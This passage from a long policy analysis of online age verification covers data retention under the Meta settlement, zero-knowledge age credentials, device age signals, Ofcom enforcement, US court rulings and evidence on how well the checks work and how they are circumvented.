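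EPIC also objected to letting platforms keep a teenager's estimated age, with consent, to determine when the user became an adult. Keeping the estimate could spare some teenagers a second check, but it may be off by years, which makes it a poor way to tell when someone turns 18.

Texas law restricts the retention of data more tightly than its collection. It forbids pornography sites and their vendors to retain identifying information, but the age-check methods it accepts rely heavily on government ID. European law does more to limit collection. The Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, and Lueks and colleagues write that general data protection law will typically make document checks disproportionate for low-risk services.

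### The Meta judgment and its exceptions

Under the consent judgment, Meta and its vendors may hold age assurance data only for the minimum time they need to determine a user's age status. They must then immediately queue it for deletion and delete it "in a reasonable period of time". EFF objects that the judgment does not define this period.

Meta may also keep metadata about the age-check method a user went through if it needs this to detect circumvention. In the text EFF quotes, the 90-day limit begins only when Meta no longer needs the metadata, so Meta could keep some of it for years. EFF describes this as a 90-day allowance, which understates how long that could be.

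The deletion rule does not cover a user's stated birth date or the result of the check. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* (2026) points out that the rule therefore covers only the material gathered between those two steps. Keeping the result is reasonable, since Meta would otherwise have to check everyone repeatedly, but it leaves Meta with a lasting record of who is a teenager.

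Meta may not use the retained data for other purposes "unless legally required". In its first statement on the settlement, EFF argued that the safeguards do not stop states from using data collected under the agreement for other law enforcement, such as criminal investigations of abortions. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) is more favourable, welcoming the data minimisation and security requirements and the yearly audits. But EPIC objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to keep people on its apps.

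The largest exception concerns children under 13. Meta must develop a model that predicts which users are under 13, and it needs data about such children to train and test the model. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how that data is collected and used. The attorneys general therefore gave Meta a release, promising not to sue under COPPA or similar state laws over data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it finds and removes under-13s. According to ComplexDiscovery, the release covers past, present and future claims but excludes data used for advertising, marketing or optimising algorithms.

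The release does not bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main enforcer of COPPA. The FTC has issued its own policy statement on collecting information to check ages. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the statement's conditions include deleting the information promptly after use and using it only to determine the user's age. Meta's duty to build the model depends on the release and on this statement continuing to apply.

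A release seems fair to Meta, since the states want it to find these children. But other companies that build such a model do not get the same protection. A narrow exception in the statute, with the same ban on advertising, would treat all these companies equally and let legislators, rather than the parties to a lawsuit, set the terms.

### How to prove only that someone is over 18

Users cannot easily verify that a platform has deleted their data as promised. Rescorla and Cooper therefore prefer technical controls, which work even if the user does not trust the platform.

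The usual online check is hard to protect in this way. The site sends the visitor to a vendor, which checks their age on the spot and reports back. The vendor typically learns which site the person is visiting, and Lueks and colleagues consider this nearly impossible to avoid when the check and the visit happen at the same time. The alternative is to separate them:

1. An issuer that already knows the user's date of birth, such as a bank or government agency, puts it in a digital credential and signs it. Anyone can verify the signature with the issuer's public key, but only the issuer can produce it.
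2. The user's phone stores the credential in an app called a wallet.
3. Weeks later, a site asks for proof that the user is over 18 and sends the wallet a random number.
4. The wallet computes a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The proof depends on the site's random number, so nobody can record it and use it again.
5. The site verifies the proof with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. It learns that the user is over 18 and, usually, which issuer or group of issuers vouches for this.

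The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simpler example, a user wants to prove that they know a secret number *x*. Everyone knows *g* and *y* = *g*ˣ, in a number system where nobody can feasibly compute *x* from *y*. The user picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ. The site replies with a random number *c*, and the user returns *s* = *r* + *cx*. The site then checks that *g*ˢ = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

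The two sides match if the user knows *x*, because *g*ʳ⁺ᶜˣ equals *g*ʳ times (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. Someone who does not know *x* could prepare an answer for one value of *c*, but cannot predict which value the site will send. The site does not learn *x* from *s*, because the random *r* hides it. An age credential works on a similar principle but needs a much longer calculation, because the secret is a signed record and the statement being proved compares two dates.

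Lueks and colleagues say a private credential needs three properties. With selective disclosure, the wallet reveals "over 18" but hides the name and birth date. With issuer unlinkability, a bank that issues the credential cannot find out that its customer visited a gambling site. With verifier unlinkability, sites cannot use the proofs to recognise a returning visitor.

Some simpler systems lack one of these properties. An issuer can give each wallet a batch of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. Sites cannot link two visits if the wallet uses a new voucher each time. But the issuer knows who received each serial number, so it can identify a visitor if it obtains the site's records.

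France's standard requires pornography sites to offer at least one method with double anonymity, meaning that the site does not learn who the visitor is and the provider of the proof does not learn which site it is for. Vouchers seem to meet this standard as long as the site and the issuer keep their records apart. But after a breach or a court order, someone could compare the records and identify the visitors. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof prevents this comparison because it leaves no serial number that appears in both sets of records.

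The EU's age verification app was still in development in 2026. In March, Lueks and colleagues described it as a "mini wallet" that five member states were piloting alongside the EU's full digital identity framework. The framework requires all three privacy properties, but the mini wallet did not guarantee unlinkability. The EFF reported that year, in *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, that member states were moving towards age verification in a centralised app by the end of 2026. If they roll out the app without unlinkability, users will have to trust issuers and sites not to compare records.

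### What a proof of age cannot prevent

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the wallet holds an adult's credential but doesn't show that an adult is holding the phone. An older brother can set up the wallet on a 15-year-old's phone once, and the site will accept it for months. Lueks and colleagues write that stronger cryptography does very little against this unless the system can detect that the person who passed the check is not the phone's normal user. An online check at every visit is harder to get around because the brother would have to help each time, but it reveals every visit to the vendor.

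Unlinkability can make it harder to detect when adults lend their credentials. If a hundred teenagers use one adult's credential, a site that cannot link the proofs cannot distinguish them from proofs by a hundred different adults. A designer can limit how many proofs a wallet produces each day, which would stop large-scale sharing but not an adult lending a credential to a younger sibling.

Credentials also exclude people who have no document, no relationship with an issuer or no suitable phone. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID, and mention homeless people, migrants and international visitors as groups at risk of exclusion. Fallback methods help, but they can create a tiered system in which a German citizen proves their age privately and a tourist has to upload a passport to see the same page.

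Age checks can also increase tracking on sites that used to need no account. Private browsing doesn't keep cookies between sessions, so a visitor who uses it has to prove their age again on the next visit. An account may be easier for both the visitor and the site, but it lets the site record everything the visitor watches, even if the proof of age itself is perfectly private.

### Age signals from the device

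As passed in 2025, California's AB 1043 requires operating system providers, starting in 2027, to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. The provider must then tell any app that requests it which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. A developer that receives this information generally counts as knowing the user's age range.

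This reduces how much data is shared. A parent enters a birth date once, and 50 apps receive an age bracket without collecting a document or a face image. But the act does not require the operating system to verify the date, so the signal rests on self-declaration. And because every app receives the same signal, a child whose parent enters the wrong year, or who uses a parent's old phone, may look like an adult to all of them.

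An operating system could check a user's age properly, for example by reading the chip in an identity document or estimating age from a face without sending the image off the device. Lueks and colleagues see few new privacy risks in this, because the device probably has access to such data already. They are more concerned about power, since Apple and Google would control the age signal for most phones and small open-source systems might struggle to comply. Meta has argued that Apple and Google should bear the duty to check ages, and according to EFF it agreed in its settlement to consider their signals.

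The signal also identifies child users to every app that requests it. Most developers will use this to protect children, but a dishonest one could use it to find them. A purpose limit is therefore necessary even when the data is only a single age bracket.

### The Discord breach

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at an outside vendor. Attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. ComplexDiscovery reports that the vendor used these photos to review age-related appeals, and that the 70,000 figure doesn't include people whose other data the attackers accessed.

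The breach is a good reason to judge an age check by its appeal process as well as its first step, because users often have to show ID when they appeal. ChatGPT's appeals through Persona can also involve ID. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom ComplexDiscovery cites, wrote that face estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. If she is right, these groups will also have to hand over documents more often.

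The number of documents a breach can expose depends heavily on how soon the vendor deletes them. Suppose a platform receives 250,000 appeals that each include an image of an ID, spread evenly over a year. If the vendor deletes each image after a day, it holds about 700 at any time. If it keeps them for 30 days, it holds about 20,000, and if it never deletes them, it holds all 250,000 by the end of the year.

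Evidence for an appeal probably has to be kept longer than data from a first check, because a person may have to review it and the user may dispute the decision. A law could still require deletion within days of that decision, and apply the rule to every vendor and support system that receives a copy. It could also require an appeal route that accepts proof of age from a digital wallet, so that the vendor would have no image that could leak.

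### Deletion and audit

Regulators need evidence to find out how often checks are wrong, and deleting the data from checks destroys some of that evidence. New York requires platforms to keep certain records for at least five years, according to Inside Privacy. These cover each attempted check, the method that confirmed the user's age status, the date and the result, along with monthly totals for each method. From these records, the attorney general could learn, for example, that 10,000 people attempted a face scan and 6,000 passed, but not how many of the 6,000 were 15.

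Some companies have responded to this uncertainty by keeping too much data. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports a preliminary finding of the Australian trial that some vendors were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age, though no regulator had asked for such tools. The testers blamed a lack of guidance, which suggests that a law should list the records companies must keep and forbid them from keeping any others.

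The Meta judgment creates a similar conflict. The auditor may inspect raw data and internal documents, and EFF says the settlement increases surveillance, partly through the monitoring needed to supply that data. ComplexDiscovery recommends separate retention schedules for users' data and for compliance records such as test results and certifications. It adds that plaintiffs in other lawsuits may be able to demand the compliance records, which gives a company some reason to record less.

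EPIC sees less of a conflict. In its comments on New York's draft, it argued that platforms do not need to keep even de-identified data, because outside bodies run the certification tests and a platform can gather the figures for its reports before deleting anything. These methods can provide laboratory accuracy and monthly totals, but they do not reveal errors among real users, because the platform does not know their true ages.

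A regulator could measure many of those errors without any user's data by hiring testers whose ages it knows, like the mystery shoppers in the Australian trial. With 1,000 testers aged 14 and 15, a measured false acceptance rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Adult testers could be used to measure false rejections. This method works well for face scans and ID checks but is much harder to apply to age inference, because testers would have to use a new account naturally for months to produce a meaningful result. A regulator auditing an age predictor like ChatGPT's may therefore need records from real accounts, preferably from a small sample of users who agree to confirm their age.

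### Writing privacy properties into law

Lueks and colleagues argue that legislators should go beyond principles such as "data minimisation", because companies can claim to follow them with very different systems. They would have the law require selective disclosure, both kinds of unlinkability, no retention beyond the proof of age, and public protocols that experts have reviewed, without naming a product. Rescorla and Cooper proposed a more specific requirement for New York, to offer a zero-knowledge method once Apple or Google provides one that follows a public specification.

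The argument for these proposals resembles the one for publishing error limits. A vendor can build to a stated property and an outside expert can test whether a protocol has it, whereas whether deletion is "reasonable" depends on what happens inside a company. But fewer methods would qualify. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that no single method is best on all of accuracy, availability, privacy and resistance to circumvention, so a strict privacy rule may exclude more adults or let in more minors.

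Lueks and colleagues recommend parental controls first, checks on the device second and wallets third, partly because any of these can be circumvented and the simpler ones do less harm. They make an exception where criminal law forbids giving material to minors, because a site then needs proof that someone checked the visitor's age.

In its post on zero-knowledge proofs, EFF argues that most age verification laws fail to keep children out and threaten everyone's privacy, and it doubts that better cryptography can fix these problems. The objection is weaker against a good wallet than against a passport upload, but a wallet doesn't help adults whom no issuer will vouch for. It also makes further demands easy to add. Lueks and colleagues note that a tool for proving age can also prove nationality, gender or residence status, and that no technical means can confine it to age. The law itself would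 have to limit what a site may ask a wallet to prove.

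## Penalties, audits and court review

Rules about errors and data don't protect people if companies can ignore them without penalty. Ofcom has fined a series of mostly small companies, few of which have paid. American states have instead made one very large company, Meta, accept an independent auditor. US courts also decide whether a state may require age checks at all.

### What a company is liable for

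A company does not normally break these laws just because one teenager gets past its age check. Ofcom's *Youngtek Solutions Ltd confirmation decision* describes the British duty as one concerning a service's systems and processes, so Ofcom has to show that the system was inadequate. New York's act bans personalised feeds for minors without parental consent but excuses a platform that used commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods to establish that the user was an adult. In Texas, a child's visit to a pornography site can increase the penalty by up to $250,000, but only if the visit resulted from a breach of the age-check rules.

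In Britain, failing to give the regulator, Ofcom, information it requests is a separate breach, so a company can be fined for ignoring Ofcom's questions even if its age checks are good.

The maximum penalties differ greatly:

| Place | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Ofcom |
| Australia | A$49.5 million when the age limit took effect | A court, at eSafety's request |
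| New York | $5,000 per violation | A court, at the attorney general's request |

The British maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). The 10% limit therefore applies once revenue passes £180 million. For a company with revenue of £100 billion, the British maximum is £10 billion, while the Australian maximum is roughly two hours' revenue. New York's maximum is $5,000 per violation, which would come to $50 million for 10,000 affected children if a court counted each child as a separate violation.

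### Ofcom's fines

The fine on AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, reveals the most about what "highly effective" means. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* (2025), some of the sites had no age check for at least four months after the duty began. Others asked for a photo but had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, so a child could upload a picture of an adult. Ofcom decided that this method was not capable of being highly effective and fined AVS £1 million, plus £50,000 for not answering an information request.

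The table below draws on Ofcom's notices of December 2025 and February, May, June, July and September 2026, and on Antoniou's *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (2026). Some outcomes come from a law firm's log, Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

| Provider | Fine for age checks | Fine for not answering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group, December 2025 | £1 million | £50,000 | Added better checks after the decision |
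| Kick Online Entertainment, February 2026 | £800,000 | £30,000 | Added better checks after a provisional decision |
| 8579 LLC, February 2026 | £1.35 million | £50,000 | Ofcom ordered it to add checks immediately |
| Youngtek Solutions, May 2026 | £500,000 | £100,000 | Had added checks in September 2025 |
| First Time Videos, June 2026 | £80,000 | – | Paid and blocked UK users |
| Provider of Fapello, July 2026 | £600,000 | £30,000 | Blocked UK users |
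| Provider of Xgroovy, September 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 | Added checks, then blocked UK users |

Most of these companies had no age checks at all, so the decisions give little guidance on how good a check must be. Even the AVS decision only rules out a method that a child could defeat with a photo from the internet, and it sets no limit on how many 17-year-olds a face scan may let through.

Fines for withholding information are much smaller than fines for missing age checks. AVS added acceptable checks after eight days of penalties at £1,000 a day, but let the £300-a-day penalty for withholding information run for the full 60 days, reaching a nominal £18,000. A company may find it cheaper to withhold information that would reveal more sites without checks.

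Ofcom sets fines mainly to deter breaches, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*. It also considers harm, the company's size and cooperation, and any steps the company took to prevent the breach. Ofcom fined Itai Tech only £50,000 for its age-check failures, apparently because the company withdrew its site from the UK soon after the investigation opened.

More fines followed on November 27, 2026, including £285,000 for the provider of Porntrex, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. *Age Verification Laws* (2026), a blog post by the face-recognition company CaraComp, puts the total for four providers at £875,000, including the largest fine of £400,000 for Web Prime.

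### The Pornhub investigation

In September 2026, Ofcom opened a harder case, an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. Aylo does have an age check, which has relied on signals from Apple since May. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom is concerned Aylo may not have examined this method carefully enough before adopting it.

The investigation will not cover how Apple runs its checks. In Ofcom's view, the site remains responsible for the whole process even when another company does the checking. This gives the site a reason to demand test results from its supplier, but a small site has little power to make Apple provide them. If device signals become common, regulators may need to test the signals themselves. Otherwise, thousands of sites would each have to investigate the same system.

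In September, Ofcom published questions for companies to ask their age-check vendors, including about error rates, challenge ages and appeals. A site that can show it asked these questions and acted on the answers presumably has a better defence than one that relied on an advertisement.

### Why most of the fines are unpaid

By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Griffiths (2026) to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. First Time Videos' £80,000 appears to account for more than half of the money received.

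The main reason is that most of these companies are abroad. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts nine fined companies that were based outside the UK or did not say where they were based. Together they owed £6.1 million for April 2025 to June 2026, excluding daily penalties.

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise Ofcom has to find assets or responsible people in another country and hope that a court there will recognise the British judgment. Griffiths writes that some companies have incorporated in places with sparse public registers to make this harder.

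Yet several companies in the table added age checks or left the British market without paying their fines. They may have feared a block more than a fine. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which are orders requiring internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop serving it. These are available only if the site is still breaking its duties, so a company can escape the threat by adding checks or blocking British users, even though it still owes the fine.

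Griffiths suggested several changes to the committee:

- Courts could issue orders in advance against sites that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, for example by lifting their block on UK users.
- Ofcom could seek an order solely because a company has not paid a fine.
- For an urgent interim order, Ofcom would need grounds to suspect a breach. It now has to show that a breach is likely, which takes almost as much evidence as a full order.
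- The law would state clearly that an order can extend to copies of a site without a new court application.

He also suggested that Ofcom itself could order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards, because court processes are slow.

Extending orders to copies seems the easiest change to justify, since a company can otherwise defeat a block by changing its web address. Blocking a site over an unpaid fine is more troubling. If the site has since introduced good age checks, the block protects no child and takes lawful material away from adults. Cutting off British advertising or payments first would put pressure on the company with less harm to its users.

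### Australia's large platforms

Enforcement in Australia has been slower and has focused on large companies. Ten months after the age limit took effect, the government was reportedly still preparing to sue Meta and three other large platforms.

Part of the delay comes from what eSafety has to prove. Ofcom could fine most of its targets by showing that they had no age check. A large platform can point to many measures it has taken, and eSafety has to show that together they fell short of reasonable steps. eSafety also has to persuade a judge before a company faces the maximum penalty, whereas Ofcom imposes its own fines, which companies can appeal afterwards.

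A successful case would be worth the wait because the judgment would help define "reasonable steps" for every platform. The companies also do too much business in Australia to easily ignore a penalty the way an anonymous pornography site can.

### Meta's auditor

The Meta judgment relies on continuous supervision. According to the California Attorney General's announcement, an independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", will report regularly and may take concerns to the attorneys general. The yearly audits cover raw data and internal documents. The announcement does not state how long the auditor will serve, although Meta's payments of up to $17 billion run over ten years.

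An auditor with this access can find information that an outside regulator would struggle to get, such as how many accounts classified as adult later turned out to belong to children. The auditor also has the right to contact the attorneys general directly, so Meta's managers cannot keep an unwelcome finding inside the company.

British law gives Ofcom powers that could serve a similar purpose. Linklaters' *The UK’s Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) reports that Ofcom was considering whether to require reports by outside experts and to watch companies' age checks remotely in real time. Ofcom had said it would reserve these powers for the most serious cases.

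Supervision of this kind suits a large company that cannot easily leave the market. It would be far too expensive for the more than 100,000 companies that Ofcom regulates, many of which could move or close when an auditor arrived. Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services by December 2025. It chose its targets in pornography partly by their number of users, which is a sensible way to protect the most children with limited staff. For small sites, pressure on payment companies and internet providers will probably achieve more than audits. A handful of large AI developers would be more like Meta than like these small sites.

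A settlement with one company leaves its competitors free to do less. The Meta judgment partly addresses this problem by tightening some terms if other platforms accept similar ones. The default daily limit for teenagers would then fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would run from 10 pm to 7 am. If Meta adopted these limits alone, it would risk losing teenagers to an app with weaker ones.

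### Challenges in British courts

Companies can appeal against Ofcom's enforcement decisions to the Upper Tribunal. According to Linklaters, the tribunal will examine whether Ofcom acted lawfully rather than rehear the whole case. This gives Ofcom considerable freedom to decide what "highly effective" means, because the tribunal could uphold a reasonable decision that it would not have made itself.

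Meta has challenged how Ofcom calculates revenue for fees and maximum fines. It argues, among other things, that Ofcom should count revenue from UK users rather than worldwide revenue. For a company that earns £100 billion worldwide, including £5 billion from UK users, this change would cut the maximum fine from £10 billion to £500 million. On March 6, 2026, a judge gave Meta permission to bring the case, according to the High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026). Linklaters, which represents Meta, reported that the hearing was due in October.

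### What the US Supreme Court allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. The fate of such a law often depends on how strictly a court reviews it:

| Standard | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
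| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a trade association for the adult industry challenged the Texas law on pornography sites. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 on June 27, 2025.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the state's power to keep sexual material from minors if it is obscene for them, even when adults have a right to see it. The Court had recognised this power in *Ginsberg v. New York* in 1968. Thomas reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the power to enforce it by ordinary means, such as asking for proof of age. On this reasoning, adults have no right to avoid the check, and the burden on them is only incidental to a lawful rule about minors.

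That reasoning led him to apply intermediate scrutiny, which the Texas law passed. Protecting children is an important interest, and websites already used government ID and transactional data to check ages. Texas did not have to prove that a milder measure, such as filtering software on children's devices, would work less well.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that strict scrutiny should apply because the law burdens adults' access to speech they are entitled to see, based on the content of that speech. The Court had applied that standard in four earlier cases about sexual material. Kagan accepted that Texas might still win, but only if it showed that no equally effective alternative would burden adults less. She also distinguished showing ID to a shop assistant from giving it to a website, which could keep a record of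 the person and what they watched.

The disagreement affects privacy. Under Kagan's test, Texas might have to explain why its law could not require a more private method, such as a wallet that proves only that the user is over 18. The majority's test lets Texas rely on established methods even if a more private one exists.

### Why rulings on social media laws differ

*Paxton* does not settle whether states can set age limits for social media, because Thomas started from the premise that minors had no right to see the material at issue, and they do have a right to see most of what is on social media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

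Courts have reached different results partly because the laws differ and partly because they were answering different legal questions.

| State law | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: parental consent for minors' accounts | A trial court struck it down in March 2025 | It selected platforms by content and failed strict scrutiny |
| Mississippi: age checks and parental consent for accounts | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in August 2025 | The Court gave none |
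| California: parental consent for addictive feeds | An appeals court left most of it in force in September 2025 | The challenge to the whole feed rule failed, and it was too early to judge the age-check duty |
| Florida: no accounts for children under 14 | An appeals court let the state enforce it in November 2025 | It was probably neutral about content and passed intermediate scrutiny |

How a law defines the platforms it covers can decide a court challenge. Florida's law covers platforms based on features such as endless scrolling and on how much time young people spend on them, so the appeals court could treat it as a rule about design. The Arkansas law covered platforms based on the kind of social interaction they offered and exempted others, which the trial court saw as a distinction based on content.

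In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down a whole law before a state has applied it. The challenger has to consider the full range of services and activities the law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. This is difficult when a law applies to dozens of different apps.

A court can also let a state enforce a law without finding the law constitutional. In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. He still agreed that the state could enforce it for now, because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms justified blocking it immediately. The Florida order was temporary too, so a later judgment could reverse the result.

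New York's rules most resemble California's, since both restrict a feature and let minors keep their accounts. They should be easier to defend than a ban on accounts, because a teenager can still read and post. But in *Moody* the Court also treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression, at least when the platform is applying its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to what users click on and watch. New York's case may depend on the answer, because its act was written to restrict these feeds.

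## What changed after the checks began

Courts can decide whether a state may require age checks, but only evidence from actual use can show whether the checks protect children. The evidence covers four measures, and checks that succeed on one may still fail on the next.

| Measure | A good result | Why the next measure may still be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Services that adopted checks | Most large sites check ages | A site may check only a few of its users |
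| Users who met a check | Millions of people complete one | Minors may pass it or go to a site without one |
| Minors who still got through | Few minors reach the restricted service | They may see similar material elsewhere |
| Harm avoided | Fewer children see or suffer something harmful | – |

Completed checks are easy to count, but the harm a law prevents is the hardest effect to measure because nobody can observe what a child would have seen without the law.

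### Pornography sites in Britain

The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to assess how services use age checks and how well the checks work. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) mainly covers the second half of 2025, when the wider child-protection duties had just begun. Ofcom used its legal powers to collect data from 32 services: 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. The sample is not representative, so Ofcom also used traffic estimates and surveys of children.

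The 32 services carried out over 69 million age checks from July to December, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Face estimation was the most common method, and 91% of the services offered it. By June 2026, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British visitors. All of the top ten checked ages. But the top 100 receive little more than a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, and less popular sites are much less likely to check ages.

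Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks and spent little time there. The other half, 4% of the whole group, visited sites that displayed pornography without a check, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw some. Search engines often led children to pornography sites, and Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make sites without age checks harder to find.

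In its summary, Ofcom concluded that "when implemented properly, highly effective age checks work". This seems right for individual sites, but the direct comparison with earlier behaviour is based on only five children, who visited pornography sites both in this study and in one from before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub later visited 25 sites. Pornhub's check may have worked as intended and still led him to use sites with weaker rules.

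Traffic estimates, which include adults, also suggest that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Of 17 sites that never added checks, ten gained visitors, by between 8% and 365%. The estimates leave out people who had already turned on a VPN, so the true fall is probably smaller. Some of the fall seems real, because 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography in a Lucy Faithfull Foundation survey that Ofcom cites.

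### Where American users went

Studies of American state laws give better estimates of this movement. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a panel of about 550,000 adults. Pornhub blocked states at different times as their laws took effect, so the researchers could compare changes in each blocked state with changes over the same weeks in states where Pornhub was still available. The panel's software recorded visits even when someone used a VPN.

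For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the blocks:

- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the laws, and continued
- 30 hours continued on sites that had complied, which the researchers attribute to VPNs
- 10 hours moved from sites that complied to sites that did not
- 10 hours stopped

Out of 100 hours of viewing, 50 were on sites without checks, and the laws could hardly affect those. Only ten of the 50 hours on sites that complied disappeared.

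These figures measure the effect of a block more than the effect of an age check. Pornhub blocked all users in nearly every state with a law, so adults willing to prove their age could not do so there. Adults in Britain have had less reason to use a VPN or change sites, since most large sites let them in after a check. The American data also leave out private browsing, which many people use for pornography.

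The panel included no minors, and Brown and colleagues call the indirect evidence about them inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also get around a block. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in other homes, perhaps because some of the viewers were children.

Web searches show movement in the same direction. *Age verification and public adaptation* compares states that passed laws with a weighted combination of states that did not, a method called synthetic control. Over three months, searches for a large site without checks rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These figures do not measure how many hours of use moved, and someone who turns on a VPN may appear to be searching from another state. Brown and colleagues also describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues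 that compared site traffic in five states with laws and ten without. It also found that users moved to sites without checks, while total visits to 24 popular adult sites fell.

### Dating services in Britain

A service can check every user and still let minors in. All four dating services in Ofcom's sample required an age check before entry. Yet 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025. The share was the same in May, before the child-protection duties began. Visitors' average time on each app in December ranged from one to four hours, which suggests that some got past the check.

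The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, so its margin of error is about six percentage points and the survey could have missed a moderate fall. But the checks had obvious weaknesses. Several of the services used face estimation without a challenge age, and two had no liveness detection. The services have since begun to fix these problems.

The checks looked much more effective in the services' own data. After the initial check, the services identified fewer than 0.04% of users as under 18. Given how many teenagers were using the apps, it seems more likely that the services rarely detected minors after the initial check than that almost none got in.

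### Social media in Britain

Five of the nine social media services in the sample ask for a check only when a user tries to open adult content or features. Between 2% and 5% of their active users completed a check in a given month. Checking only at that point spares most people from handing over data, but it protects children only if the service has labelled the harmful content correctly.

The other four services rely first on age inference. Ofcom asked each service how many users it treated as children and compared the answer with its own estimate. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Different counting methods could explain part of the gap, because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Still, Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users, and that the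 results reinforced its "long-standing, serious doubts" about some inference models.

Children's exposure to harmful content hardly changed. In late 2025, 73% of those aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing some in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties began. However, the share who had come across something inappropriate that upset them fell from 29% to 24%.

Weak age checks are only one possible reason for the lack of progress. Even if a platform correctly identifies a 13-year-old, its moderators may miss a post about self-harm, and its recommendation system may then promote it to the child.

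### How many children get round the checks

In one Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round strong age checks, such as face scans, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom warns that children may be reluctant to admit it.

The low figure may also reflect how few children had faced a strong check, since a child who only has to type in a birth date has nothing difficult to get round. Another survey covered children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles. Among those who recalled being asked to prove their age, 43% had faced something stronger than self-declaration by January 2026, up from 25% the previous July.

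A different survey found far more circumvention. According to StartupNiti's *UK survey reveals children bypass age checks, parents often permit it*, 32% of children aged 9 to 16 told the online safety group Internet Matters that they had bypassed an age check in the past two months. A quarter of parents had helped or knowingly ignored it. The two surveys may define a bypass differently, and if Internet Matters counted false birth dates, that could explain its higher figure.

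VPN use is weak evidence of circumvention. A quarter of British children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the six months before March 2026, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In research by the charity Childnet, which Ofcom cites, the most common reasons for using a VPN were staying safe online and protecting privacy.

National totals are even harder to interpret. Ofcom estimates that daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million before the duties to 2.2 million afterwards, and that the increase lasted. The UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* cites an earlier Ofcom estimate, made before Ofcom changed its data supplier, that the number had fallen back to 900,000 by November 2025. Neither estimate shows how many of the new users were children.

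### Australia's under-16s

Platforms in Australia have removed or restricted millions of accounts, but that count does not show how many children left. Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out that one child can have several accounts. Children can also open new ones.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by the regulator eSafety, is more informative. It questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

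| Survey result | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
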